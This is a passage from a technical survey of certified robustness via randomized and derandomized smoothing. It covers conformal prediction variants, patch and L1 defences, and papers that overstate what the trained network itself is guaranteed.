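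Without the confidence bound, a program that put the raw share of votes straight into the formula for R could report too large a radius. If the true share is 90% and σ = 0.5, the correct radius is 0.64. In about 6% of runs, the base network would return A on at least 95 of 100 noisy copies, and the program would report a radius of 0.82 or more. If the network returned A on all 100, the reported radius would be infinite. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* calls the correction essential because without it a certificate is valid only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

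### A proof for the exact average and a program without a correction

*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2021), by Gendler, Weng and colleagues, left out this correction. The paper combines smoothing with conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of labels instead of just one. The user chooses a coverage level, such as 90%, and the set contains the true label with at least that probability. Standard conformal prediction has four steps.

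1. Set aside labelled images that played no part in training. This is the calibration set.
2. For each image, compute a score for how badly the network's output fits the true label. A common choice is one minus the probability the network gives that label.
3. Sort the scores and choose a threshold. For 90% coverage with 99 calibration images, the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new image, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

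If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its true label's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among their scores, so it has a 90% chance of being in one of the lowest 90. This holds for any network and any score, but the 90% is an average over images, so coverage can be lower for a particular class.

An attacker breaks this argument by changing the new image until the true label's score exceeds the threshold. Gendler and colleagues' randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP) limits how far the score can rise by averaging it over all noisy copies of the image and applying Φ⁻¹ to the average. If the original score lies between 0 and 1, the transformed average has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, like the smoothed class scores described earlier. A perturbation of length r can raise it by at most r/σ, so RSCP adds r/σ to the threshold. With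 r = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, a cut-off of 0.60 on the averaged score becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.60) + 0.5) ≈ 0.77.

This proves coverage for the exact average, which, like p_A, a program cannot compute for a neural network. The RSCP program estimated the average from a finite number of noisy copies and treated the estimate as exact. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, pointed out that the estimation error was not bounded and concluded that the guarantee was invalid in practice. Romano and Weng had both worked on the original method. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, also note that the estimate was not corrected for this error.

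RSCP's proof was flawed, but its sets met their 90% target when Yan and colleagues tested them with an attack that Salman and colleagues had designed for smoothed classifiers. The sets contained the true label for 93% to 96% of the attacked images on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. But this is evidence from one attack, and RSCP was meant to replace such evidence with a proof.

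Massena and colleagues found a separate error in another theorem of the 2021 paper, one that gave a minimum coverage for ordinary conformal prediction under attack. They say the mistake has "an overfitting flavor" and avoid it by measuring coverage on extra images not used for calibration. A 2024 paper on robust prediction sets had repeated the mistake.

### Using the estimate as the score

Yan and colleagues explain why it is difficult to repair RSCP by putting a confidence bound on every estimated average. The threshold depends on every calibration score, so all the bounds must hold at once. If 10,000 calibration images each have a bound that holds with probability 0.999, and the errors are independent, the probability that they all hold is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.000045. Each bound would need a far smaller chance of failure, which makes it wider. With 256 noisy copies per image, the standard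 inequality gives a margin of 0.116 at a failure probability of one in a thousand. Lowering that probability to one in ten million, which would keep the total for 10,000 images at one in a thousand, widens the margin to 0.177.

Their method, RSCP+, avoids most of these bounds by using the estimate from 256 copies as the score, instead of the exact average. Conformal prediction works with any score, including a random one, as long as the program computes it in the same way for calibration images and new images, with independent noise. The estimate therefore needs no correction on unaltered images.

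The argument needs the exact average only to bound the effect of an attack on the new image. Ŝ(x) is the estimated score of the true label on the clean image, S(x) is the exact average, and x′ is the attacked image. The argument has three steps.

1. With probability at least 1 − β, S(x) is at most Ŝ(x) + b.
2. By the Lipschitz property, S(x′) is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(x)) + r/σ).
3. With probability at least 1 − β, Ŝ(x′) is at most S(x′) + b.

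The margin b is √(ln(1/β)/(2n)), where n is the number of noisy copies. Together the links bound the estimated score after an attack in terms of the estimated score before it. Only two bounds can fail, however large the calibration set is. With β = 0.001, the total failure probability is 0.002, so RSCP+ calibrates at 90.2% instead of 90%.

With b = 0.116 and r/σ = 0.5, the margins raise the cut-off for a calibrated threshold of 0.60 from about 0.77 in the uncorrected method to about 0.97. Once the calibrated threshold exceeds about 0.64, the cut-off exceeds 1. No score can be higher than 1, so every label enters the set. This happened when Yan and colleagues applied RSCP+ to the original scores. The sets contained all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet, so the guarantee was valid but useless.

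To shrink the sets, they replace each original score with its rank among 500 held-out images and apply an S-shaped curve before smoothing. This keeps the order of the scores but leaves fewer just above the threshold, so raising the threshold adds fewer labels. The table gives the average number of labels per set when the score is one minus the label's probability. The uncorrected results come from attacked images.

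| Dataset | RSCP, no correction | RSCP+, original scores | RSCP+, transformed scores, 256 copies | RSCP+, transformed scores, 1,024 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.1 | 10 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.3 | 100 | 26.1 | 12.4 |
| ImageNet | 16.6 | 1,000 | 59.1 | 10.3 |

The ImageNet results for transformed scores also use a sharper inequality for the margin. With 1,024 copies, the corrected sets are smaller than the original uncorrected ones, but much of that reduction comes from the transformation. Applying the transformation to uncorrected RSCP gives sets of 1.8, 10.8 and 8.5 labels. The corrected sets at 1,024 copies, which have a valid guarantee, are about 10% to 20% larger than these.

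Yan and colleagues repeated each experiment with 50 random splits of the data into calibration and test images. The ImageNet average of 59.1 labels had a standard deviation of 136 because the method sometimes returned all 1,000 labels. They expect more noisy copies to reduce this problem.

### Certifying a single noisy pass

RSCP+ certifies the program that runs, but it still uses the exact average as an intermediate step and needs two margins. RCP1, the method Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) introduce in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, removes the estimate. It adds noise once to each calibration image and once to each new image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction on the resulting scores with a stricter coverage level.

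The proof applies the smoothing theorem to a yes-or-no question: does the true label enter the set? For a fixed calibration set and a given image, the answer depends only on the noise added to that image. Let c be the probability that it is yes. If an attacker moves the image by r, the vote-share floor guarantees that the probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ).

c varies from image to image, and conformal prediction guarantees only its average. The proof therefore needs one more fact, that this floor is a convex function of c. The average of the floors is then at least as high as the floor of the average. Suppose that c is 80% for half of the images and 100% for the other half, with r/σ = 0.5. The floors are 63% and 100%, which average about 82%. Applying the formula to the average c of 90% gives 78%, so the formula is safe.

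To guarantee 90% coverage under attack, RCP1 reverses the formula and calibrates at Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + r/σ), which is about 96.3% for r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. The program draws a single answer at random, and the guarantee is about the probability of that draw. It needs no confidence bound because it doesn't estimate any probability.

Zargarbashi and colleagues compare RCP1 with BinCP, a 2025 method that needs far fewer samples than RSCP+. RCP1's sets are about as small as those BinCP produces with 64 to 128 passes per image. With a diffusion denoiser and a large vision transformer, 5,000 ImageNet images took 2 minutes 46 seconds with RCP1 and about 5 hours 55 minutes with BinCP at 128 passes. Zargarbashi and colleagues don't claim that RCP1 beats BinCP when computation is unlimited, and they report that RCP1's sets for the same image vary more from run to run.

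RCP1 guarantees coverage only on average over the noise, whereas earlier methods guarantee that if the set for the clean image contains the true label, so does the larger set for the attacked image. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that an attacker can break RCP1's guarantee if the noise is fixed.

A developer could easily fix the noise by accident, for example by setting a constant random seed to make results reproducible. If the program adds the same noise pattern e to every image, its output is the network's output at x + e. An attacker who knows e then faces an ordinary deterministic network and can search for a perturbation that works against it. The smoothing theorem gives no protection because the noise is no longer random. A vote over 100 fixed noise patterns has the same weakness, since it is also a deterministic function, with an irregular boundary that can differ from g's.

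*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* allows the attacker to know the network, the clean image and the procedure, but requires the program to draw new noise for each query after the attacker has chosen the perturbation. Under that condition, the seed doesn't have to stay secret forever.

### Proxy certificates and what they cover

That paper, by the same three researchers, applies the single-pass idea to certificates for classifiers. Its standard certificate takes 2,000 passes per image. The proxy certificate (ProxC) replaces the compute-heavy part with a one-pass approval test. The program adds noise once, runs f and approves the predicted class if f's score for it is above a cut-off.

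Choosing the cut-off requires 200 to 500 unlabelled images of the kind the system will receive.

1. The program runs the full certificate on each image. If the certificate accepts an image, no perturbation within the radius can change its class, so approving it cannot be a mistake.
2. It adds noise once to each remaining image and records f's score for the predicted class.
3. It sets the cut-off so that approvals of these remaining images are rare enough, as a share of all the images.

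False approvals must be rare enough during calibration to allow for an attack. To keep them below 5% at r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the calibration limit is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.5), or about 1.6%. An attack within that radius can raise the average from 1.6% to at most 5%.

The 5% limit applies to the share of all inputs that pass the test even though an attack has changed the predicted class. The limit holds on average over images, calibration sets and noise, so it doesn't certify any particular image. ProxC-A, a variant that needs less compute, also takes the predicted class from the noisy pass used for the test.

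| Method | Source of the predicted class | Passes per image | What the error limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | Vote over 50 copies | 2,000 | g's answer throughout the ball around that image |
| ProxC | Vote over 50 copies | 51 | False approvals, averaged over images |
| ProxC-A | One noisy pass | 1 | The noisy pass returns a changed class and the test approves it, averaged over images |

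On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, the full certificate accepted 70.1% of images and ProxC accepted 56.1%. Images that ProxC accepted but the full certificate would have rejected made up 2.3% of all images. At radius 0.5, ProxC accepted 29.0% and the full certificate accepted 54.7%. At 0.75, calibration failed and ProxC accepted nothing. A system can also send the images that ProxC rejects to the full certificate, which took an average of 829 passes per image at radius 0.14.

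The overall limit on false approvals applies to the average across classes, so a user who cares about one class can't rely on it. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, about 12% of the approvals for cats and deer were false, compared with about 4% for ships.

ProxC's program also differs slightly from its proof. The proof requires the full certificate to be valid for the rule that supplies the predicted class. In the program, the certificate is valid for g, but a vote over 50 copies supplies the class. Where A's share is 63%, a majority of 50 copies returns A only about 96% of the time. The limit therefore holds for g's answers, and the 50-copy vote adds errors when the shares are close. In tests with attacked CIFAR-10 images, false approvals stayed well below 5%, so the effect on the measured rate appears to be small.

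ProxC-A avoids this gap because its guarantee is about the noisy pass itself. Unlike a standard certificate, the guarantee also refers directly to the base network f. Calibration compares each noisy answer with f(x), f's answer on the clean image. Under attack, the probability that the noisy pass returns a class other than f(x) and the test approves it is at most 5%, averaged over images. This limit doesn't apply to a single noiseless pass of f on the attacked image, because the certified program adds fresh noise to its input.

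## Smoothing without random sampling

The sampled classifier differs from g because Gaussian noise has far too many patterns for a program to try them all. Researchers have removed the random sampling in two ways, both called "deterministic". The first computes the vote exactly, which is possible if the noise has few possible settings or if f is simple enough for the program to add up the probabilities. The program then computes g itself, so the theorem applies to the program as it runs. The second replaces the vote with a single network that answers in one pass. This network is a new classifier, so a theorem about g covers it only if someone proves how closely the two match.

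### Votes from strips of an image

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a defence against an attacker who can change every pixel inside a small square and nothing outside it, as with a sticker on a road sign. For a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image and a 5 × 5 patch, the defence works as follows.

1. It keeps a vertical strip four columns wide and fills the rest of the image with a special value that no real pixel has.
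2. It runs f on the result. f votes for every class whose score is above a cut-off, so a strip can produce no vote or several.
3. It repeats this for all 32 starting positions, wrapping round at the edge of the image.
4. It returns the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

A patch 5 columns wide overlaps a strip 4 columns wide at 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 starting positions. The other 24 strips contain no changed pixels, so f's votes on them stay the same. At worst, the attacker takes 8 votes from the leader and gives them to the runner-up, which closes a gap of 16. A lead of 17 or more votes therefore survives, and a lead of 16 survives if the leading class wins ties. If A has 20 votes and no other class has more than 3, the worst patch leaves A ahead by 12 to 11. This holds for every 5 × 5 patch, whatever its position or content.

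Levine and Feizi's earlier defence kept scattered pixels instead of a strip. Its best version on MNIST kept 45 of the 784 pixels in each image. There are about 4 × 10^73 ways to choose those pixels, so the vote had to be estimated by sampling. With strips, there are only 32 choices.

Exact counting also certifies images that sampling would miss. Like CERTIFY, the sampled version bounds only the winner's share of the votes and assumes that a single rival gets all the rest. With 8 of 32 votes exposed, A needs more than 24 votes, so the sampled version would reject the image on which A had 20. When f voted for one class per strip, exact counting certified 57.4% of CIFAR-10 validation images. Sampling, with 10,000 draws per image from the 32 strips, certified 50.4% at its best strip width.

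A wider strip shows f more of the image but lets the patch affect more votes. The table gives validation results for a 5 × 5 patch.

| Strip width | Votes the patch can change | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 12 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 11 | 15 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

On the test set, strips of width 4 gave 83.8% clean accuracy and 57.6% certified accuracy. The previous certified defence, by Chiang and colleagues, had reached 47.8% and 30.3%. Accuracy was much lower on ImageNet, where Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of images against a 42 × 42 patch, with 44.6% clean accuracy.

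Prediction and certification use the same count, so they take the same amount of computation. This was about 0.006 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card and about 2.5 seconds of GPU time per ImageNet image. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) still describes the method as computationally demanding on ImageNet, and credits *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) with reducing the computation and improving robustness by using a vision transformer as f.

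The 2021 paper also compares strips with two faster defences. Clipped BagNet has much weaker guarantees. PatchGuard has stronger ones, but none against patches even slightly larger than the size it was set up for. With strips, each extra column of patch width lets the patch affect one more vote, so the required lead rises by only two votes.

The guarantee covers only patch attacks. When Levine and Feizi attacked their CIFAR-10 classifier with small changes to every pixel, it was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

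### One random number for the whole image

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, found a way to enumerate the noise when the attacker can change any pixel. Their certificate covers changes up to a given L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in pixel values.

The method gives each pixel a random threshold instead of adding noise to it. The threshold is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is the noise setting (at least 0.5 here). A threshold below 1 splits the brightness range into two parts, and the pixel takes the midpoint of the part it falls in. With a threshold of 0.4, a pixel of 0.3 becomes 0.2 and a pixel of 0.9 becomes 0.7. If the threshold is above 1, the pixel becomes 0.5 whatever its value was, so f gets no information about the original value.

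Suppose an attacker changes one pixel by t. The input to f changes only if that pixel's threshold lies between the old and new values, which has probability t/2λ. Adding up over all pixels, the chance that f's input changes at all is at most ‖δ‖₁/2λ, where ‖δ‖₁ is the L1 length of the perturbation. Each class's share of the vote can therefore move by no more than that, and g's answer is fixed within an L1 distance of

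λ(p_A − p_B).

Adding up probabilities in this way is valid even if the thresholds depend on one another, which makes enumeration possible. Levine and Feizi give each pixel a fixed offset, draw one random number, and add it to all the offsets, wrapping round at 2λ. Since the pixels of an ordinary image take values in steps of 1/255, it is enough to try 2λ × 255 values of that number. At the highest noise level in the CIFAR-10 tests, where λ is about 6.06, this takes about 3,090 passes, compared with 3,090 to the power 3,072 if the thresholds were independent.

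The offsets keep the images informative. If every pixel had the same threshold, 92% of the passes at this noise level would give f a uniform grey square. The certificate holds even if an attacker knows every offset, because the proof works for any choice of offsets and the program tries every shift. In the single-pass methods described earlier, an attacker who knew the fixed Gaussian noise could work around it.

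The same trick doesn't work with additive noise. Levine and Feizi show this with two pixels and a classifier that outputs 1 if the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. If both pixels receive the same noise, it cancels out, so the input (0.8, 0.2) always scores 1 and (0.6, 0.4) always scores 0. The inputs are 0.4 apart in L1 distance, so a valid certificate at that noise level would require their scores to differ by at most 0.4, but they differ by 1.

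The table compares the exact method with sampled votes under additive uniform noise on CIFAR-10, taking the best model for each radius.

| L1 radius | Sampled vote, additive noise | Exact vote, threshold noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| 1.0 | 60.4% | 63.1% |
| 2.0 | 47.1% | 51.3% |
| 4.0 | 27.1% | 36.5% |

A radius of 4.0 allows 1,020 changes of one brightness step each. At the highest noise level, the exact vote took 0.41 seconds per image and the sampled vote took 13.44 seconds. Computing the vote exactly explains most of the gain at medium noise. At high noise the thresholds matter more, because f only has to learn that 0.5 means "no information", whereas additive noise produces a wide range of uninformative values.

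Neither method gives an L2 certificate, the kind smoothing originally provided. Levine and Feizi left other norms as an open question in 2021. They cite an exact L2 method by Kao and colleagues, but its running time grows exponentially with the dimension. The method therefore smooths only a small internal layer of the network and needs a separate limit on the sensitivity of the layers before it.

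### Gaussian noise and decision stumps

Gaussian noise has infinitely many possible values, so an exact vote under Gaussian noise needs a simple f. Earlier exact methods covered linear models and nearest-neighbour classifiers. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to decision stump ensembles, which practitioners use for tabular data in fields such as medicine and finance.

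A decision stump compares one feature with a threshold and returns one of two numbers. An ensemble averages the outputs of many stumps and returns class 1 if the average is above one half. Suppose three stumps each read a different feature and return 1 if it is above 0, and 0 otherwise. If the input is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and σ is 0.5, each feature is one standard deviation above its threshold, so each stump returns 1 on 84.1% of noisy copies. The noise in each feature is independent, so a program can work out the distribution of the sum of their outputs by adding one stump at a time.

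| Stumps added | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | – | – |
| 2 | 2.5% | 26.7% | 70.8% | – |
| 3 | 0.4% | 6.4% | 33.7% | 59.6% |

The ensemble returns class 1 if the total is 2 or 3, so p_A is 93.2% and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.49 ≈ 0.75. Because there was no sampling, the certificate has no chance of being false. But without smoothing, the ensemble changes its answer as soon as two features fall to 0, which takes a perturbation of length 0.71. An exact certificate for g can therefore cover a point where f gives a different answer.

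In real ensembles, several stumps may read the same feature, so the program first merges them into one function of that feature. It also rounds the stumps' outputs to a grid of about 100 values, because the number of possible totals would otherwise grow exponentially with the number of features. The vote it computes is therefore exact for the rounded ensemble.

The program took about 1.2 seconds in total for about 2,000 MNIST images of the digits 2 and 6, with an ensemble of more than 500 stumps. At an L2 radius of 0.8, it certified 89.6% of the images, compared with 23.0% for the best earlier method, which analysed the ensemble directly without smoothing. With 100,000 samples, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, and removing the sampling removes this cap. On the digits 1 and 5, the average certified radius was 33% larger than with 100,000 samples.

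Features such as a person's occupation, which take values from a list, receive no noise. For these the program calculates the largest shift in the total that changing a given number of them could cause, and applies it to the distribution before reading off p_A. On the Adult census dataset, this certified 73.9% of cases at an L2 radius of 0.25 in the numerical features, or 61.7% if the attacker could also change one categorical feature. (Both figures give the two classes equal weight.)

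Computing the vote exactly does not make the smoothed classifier accurate if f performs poorly under noise. On a breast cancer dataset at σ = 1, smoothing an ensemble trained on clean data gave 26.3% accuracy, while smoothing one trained to account for the noise gave 100%. Horváth and colleagues note that their method, like all smoothing methods, builds a smoothed model from a base classifier, and that they "only obtain robustness guarantees for the former".

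### Graphs with an exact vote for some nodes

The same system can use both exact and sampled votes. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) certifies graph neural networks, which classify each node of a graph using messages from nearby nodes. The certificates cover an attacker who controls every feature of a few nodes.

Their main method deletes edges and masks nodes at random, runs the network on each altered graph and takes a vote, with 3,000 samples and an error rate of 1%. If messages from the attacker's nodes get through in at most a share Δ of the altered graphs, no class's vote share can change by more than Δ, so class A keeps the most votes if it leads by more than 2Δ. The same arithmetic applied to the patch, where Δ was 8/32.

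Scholten and colleagues describe an exact variant in an appendix. To classify a node, the program keeps that node and a fixed number of the others within reach, deletes the rest, and repeats this for every possible selection. Keeping 3 of 30 other nodes gives 4,060 selections, but keeping 6 of 60 gives about 50 million. They try every selection only when there are fewer than 100,000, and sample otherwise.

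They also avoid running the network repeatedly on the same input. If deleting some nodes cuts a kept node off from the target, its messages cannot reach the target, so many selections leave the same group of nodes connected to it. The program runs the network once for each group and multiplies the vote by the number of selections that produce that group. With one node in ten kept on Cora-ML, about half of the nodes received exact certificates, which took 28% as many runs as there were selections. The certificates for the other half still had a probability of error.

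### What an exact vote leaves open

Unlike sampling, an exact count gives the same answer on repeated calls, provides both the class and the certificate in one computation, and removes the need to choose α or handle abstentions. The program computes g itself, provided f always gives the same answer to the same altered input.

The base network f has no more protection than before. In the strip defence, f always receives a mostly blank image, so two networks could agree on every strip, and therefore have the same votes and certificates, yet disagree on every complete photograph. The L1 certificate doesn't cover f on ordinary images either. When λ is at least 0.5, the altered pixels always fall between the 256 levels of an ordinary image, so f never receives an ordinary image during the vote. With Gaussian noise, the vote also gives no weight to f's answer at the clean image, but f at least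 receives the same kind of input as the clean image.

Running f on one strip doesn't help either. A certificate for the strip vote means that a patch can reach at most 8 of the 32 strips, but the attacker chooses which ones. If a developer always uses the same strip, the attacker can place the patch on it.

### Training a network to be its own average

An exact vote still needs between 32 and several thousand passes when f is a deep network. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks*, tried to reduce this to one pass by retraining a network until its output on a clean image equals the average of the original network's outputs on noisy copies.

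The method relies on an old result about heat. If a metal plate has hot and cold spots, the temperature at a point some time later is an average of the starting temperatures around it, with Gaussian weights. Campbell and colleagues treat the input space as the plate and f's class scores as the starting temperatures. The function u(x, t) that starts as f and obeys

∂u/∂t = (σ²/2)Δu

is, at time t = 1, exactly the average of f over Gaussian noise of level σ. Here Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u, which is positive where u is lower than its surroundings.

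Nobody can solve this equation directly in thousands of dimensions, so they divide the time into five steps of length h = 1/5 and retrain once per step. Step k starts from the network f_k and finds the next network, v, by minimising the average over training images of

½‖v(x) − f_k(x)‖² + w(hσ²/2)‖∇v(x)‖².

The loss comes from rewriting one time step of the heat equation as a minimisation problem. Its first term keeps v close to the previous network, its second penalises steep slopes, ∇v, and the weight w sets the balance between them. The loss does not use the training labels.

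The match with the Gaussian average is loose in several ways.

- The derivation assumes that images are spread evenly over the input space, so that the loss treats every region alike. Real images fill a tiny part of it.
- With the loss in this form, the heat equation calls for w = ½. On CIFAR-10 Campbell and colleagues used w = 5, because the first term was far larger than the second early in training. In the derivation, a weight ten times as large corresponds to ten times the variance, so the target is an average at noise level 0.32 instead of the stated 0.1.
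- They average class probabilities, whereas the standard theorem concerns a vote. If f gives A a probability of 0.51 on 60% of the copies and gives B 0.95 on the rest, A wins the vote, but with two classes B wins the average by 0.67 to 0.33.

The table compares the retrained network with smoothed and undefended ones by the median L2 length of the perturbations that two attacks found. The attacks were projected gradient descent (PGD) and DDN, which looks for the shortest perturbation that works. On ImageNet an attack succeeded only if it pushed the correct class out of the top five.

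| Classifier | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DDN | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained network, one pass | 0.77 | 0.54 | 2.29 | 1.03 |
| Smoothed, noise training | 0.74 | 0.45 | 2.68 | 1.21 |
| Smoothed, adversarial training (Salman and colleagues) | 0.77 | 0.48 | 3.56 | 1.15 |
| Undefended network | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 0.86 |

DDN found shorter perturbations in every case, so its columns are the better guide. Under DDN, retraining lengthened the median perturbation by about 9% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on ImageNet. The retrained ImageNet network did better than the undefended one but not the smoothed ones, which Campbell and colleagues attribute to having stopped training early, after roughly two days per step. Retraining seems to make a single pass somewhat more robust, but the attacks used 20 steps, and a stronger attack could shrink the gains.

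### One pass to classify, thousands to certify

The certified accuracy the paper reports comes from many queries per image, despite its stronger claim that the method is "certifiably robust with only a single model query". Campbell and colleagues ran CERTIFY on the retrained network and replaced only the first small batch, used to guess the winning class, with one clean pass. They kept the large batch, with 10,000 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet.

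Their timings reflect this. Classifying a CIFAR-10 image on a GPU took 0.008 seconds with the retrained network and 0.040 seconds with the smoothed one. Certifying it took 0.38 and 0.41 seconds, respectively.

The certificate therefore covers a vote over the predictions of the retrained network v, which takes the place of f. It also shows that v and its smoothed version agree at the image itself, because the clean pass supplies the class and the sampling confirms that this class wins the vote. At any other point in the certified ball, v may predict a different class.

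A larger certified radius does not show that v is closer to the Gaussian average of f, although Campbell and colleagues also treat it as a sign of this. A network that returns the same class for every input has the largest possible radius without approximating that average.

A second bound in the paper does apply to one pass. If v is exactly a Gaussian average at noise level σ, then no perturbation shorter than

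σ√(π/2) × lead ≈ 1.25σ × lead

can change its answer, where the lead is the gap between its two highest class probabilities. (This is twice the radius that follows from the raw-score Lipschitz constant described earlier, because it bounds the gap between two scores directly instead of each score separately.) The median was 0.094 on CIFAR-10, where the bound can't exceed 0.125 at σ = 0.1. The condition in the first half of the sentence carries all the weight. A trained network is not exactly a Gaussian average, and the paper gives no limit on the difference.

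### The error bound that would repair the claim

Let u be an exact Gaussian average at noise level σ, and suppose someone proved that every class probability of v is within e of u's, both at x and at every point in the ball to be certified. If v leads by m at x, then u leads by at least m − 2e. Moving by a distance r reduces u's lead by at most r/(1.25σ), and going back from u to v costs another 2e. So v's answer is fixed within

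1.25σ(m − 4e).

For the median CIFAR-10 image, m is about 0.75. An error of e = 0.05 would shorten the radius from 0.094 to 0.069, and an error of 0.19 would reduce it to zero. The function u can be the average of any function with values between 0 and 1, not only the original f, so the mismatch in noise level wouldn't matter.

The bound e is hard to prove. The training loss measures an average over images, and v could match u on every training image yet differ from it in a thin region beside a test image. Sampling noisy copies of x can estimate u(x), and so the error at x, but the bound has to hold throughout the ball. Proving this would require controlling v at every point near x, which amounts to certifying v directly. Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant, such as LipNeXt, can already be certified directly, without any Gaussian average.

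### Estimating the vote from derivatives

Laplace-bridged smoothing, the fast method from Lin and colleagues described earlier, leaves the network unchanged and estimates its vote share with a formula, in four steps. Lin and colleagues describe the result as a formal guarantee, but the method approximates the vote share without bounding it.

1. It treats the network, up to its last layer, as a linear function around x, using its derivatives there.
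2. It treats the last layer's weights as uncertain and approximates the resulting spread of class scores with a Gaussian distribution.
3. It replaces that Gaussian with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, and ignores the correlations between class scores.
4. It draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often A comes out on top, and puts a lower confidence bound on that share into the formula for R.

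The confidence bound in the last step is correct for the Dirichlet distribution, but it doesn't bound how often the network itself returns A on noisy copies. Lin and colleagues prove a theorem about the error of replacing the Gaussian with the Dirichlet distribution. The theorem applies when the class scores vary little, and it contains a constant that they don't calculate. The program doesn't subtract the error from the vote share. No theorem covers the first step, which assumes small noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 27.7, half the diagonal of the cube that contains every such image.

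The gap between estimated and real votes is large on ImageNet and wider on CIFAR-10. For a network trained without noise, at σ = 0.5 and radius 0, counting 100,000 real votes certified the correct class on 8.4% of images, while the formula certified it on 85.4%. So on at least 77% of images, the formula certified a majority that the count did not confirm. At radius 1.0, which requires a vote share of at least 97.7%, the formula certified 75.2% of images and the count certified none.

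The radii are no more reliable as claims about the base network f. In the CIFAR-10 example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's top class lost its lead within a distance of about 0.07 from the image, so a radius of 1.0 on three quarters of the test images is implausible for a network trained without noise.

A valid version would need a proven limit e on the gap between the estimated and the true vote share, and would use the estimate minus e in the formula. Without such a limit, a developer can still test an estimate with little compute by classifying 100 real noisy copies. If the true share were 97.7%, the chance of A winning 85 or fewer of them would be about one in 94 million, so a result that low would rule the estimate out.

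## Claims that credit the trained network

Campbell and colleagues described a single-query certificate that no theorem supported, and the 2021 conformal method omitted a correction that its proof needed. A more common overstatement involves no mathematical mistake. The theorem holds and the program implements it correctly, but researchers credit the trained network with a guarantee that applies only to a vote over the network's answers.

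In 2019, Cohen and colleagues credited robustness to the smoothed classifier rather than the trained network. Their abstract begins with a way to "turn any classifier that classifies well under Gaussian noise into a new classifier", and they call only the new classifier "certifiably robust". In the introduction, they add that it has a property "that the base classifier may lack". The caption of their main results table attributes every accuracy figure to the smoothed classifier.

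Later papers often shorten the claim. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) offers a method for "provably defending any pretrained image classifier". Papers from 2025 and 2026 certify "LLM robustness" or promise that "a model remains robust". These small changes in wording produce a claim about the base network f that the theorem doesn't support.

### What recent papers name as certified

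The wording varies considerably across five papers from September 2025 to July 2026. This is a small sample, and each paper describes the smoothed classifier correctly at least once.

Seferis and colleagues have a second language model judge the replies of LLaVA 1.6 to noisy images, and they point out that the resulting vote doesn't produce the same type of result as the original model. The radius they compute doesn't apply to the original model run once, yet after their second theorem they call it a sound lower bound on "the robustness radius for the original VLM" (vision-language model), and in their figure captions they attribute the certified accuracy to LLaVA 1.6.

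The judge is also part of what they certify, and their theorems depend on how it makes mistakes. Let q be the share of replies that the judge calls harmless and ε its error rate. If it mislabels harmful and harmless replies equally often, the true share of harmless replies is

(q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

For q = 90% and ε = 5%, this is 94.4%, so q is a safe lower bound. Seferis and colleagues conclude that the radius is valid even if ε is unknown, as long as it is below one half. But a judge may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose it never mislabels a harmless reply but passes 30% of the harmful ones. If 60% of the replies are harmless, it will label 72% of them harmless, and at σ = 0.5 the radius rises from 0.13 to 0.29. The larger radius is still correct for the judge's majority verdict, because the model and the judge together can serve as the base classifier, but it is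 not correct for whether most replies are actually harmless.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies language models that classify text. Its background section defines the certified radius as the number of words an attacker can change without changing the answer of the base network f, but its corollary proves this property for the smoothed classifier g. The program that runs has several more parts.

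1. A language model picks the most important words in the text and drops the rest.
2. The program makes many copies and replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms.
3. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
4. The classifier labels these copies, and the program takes a vote.

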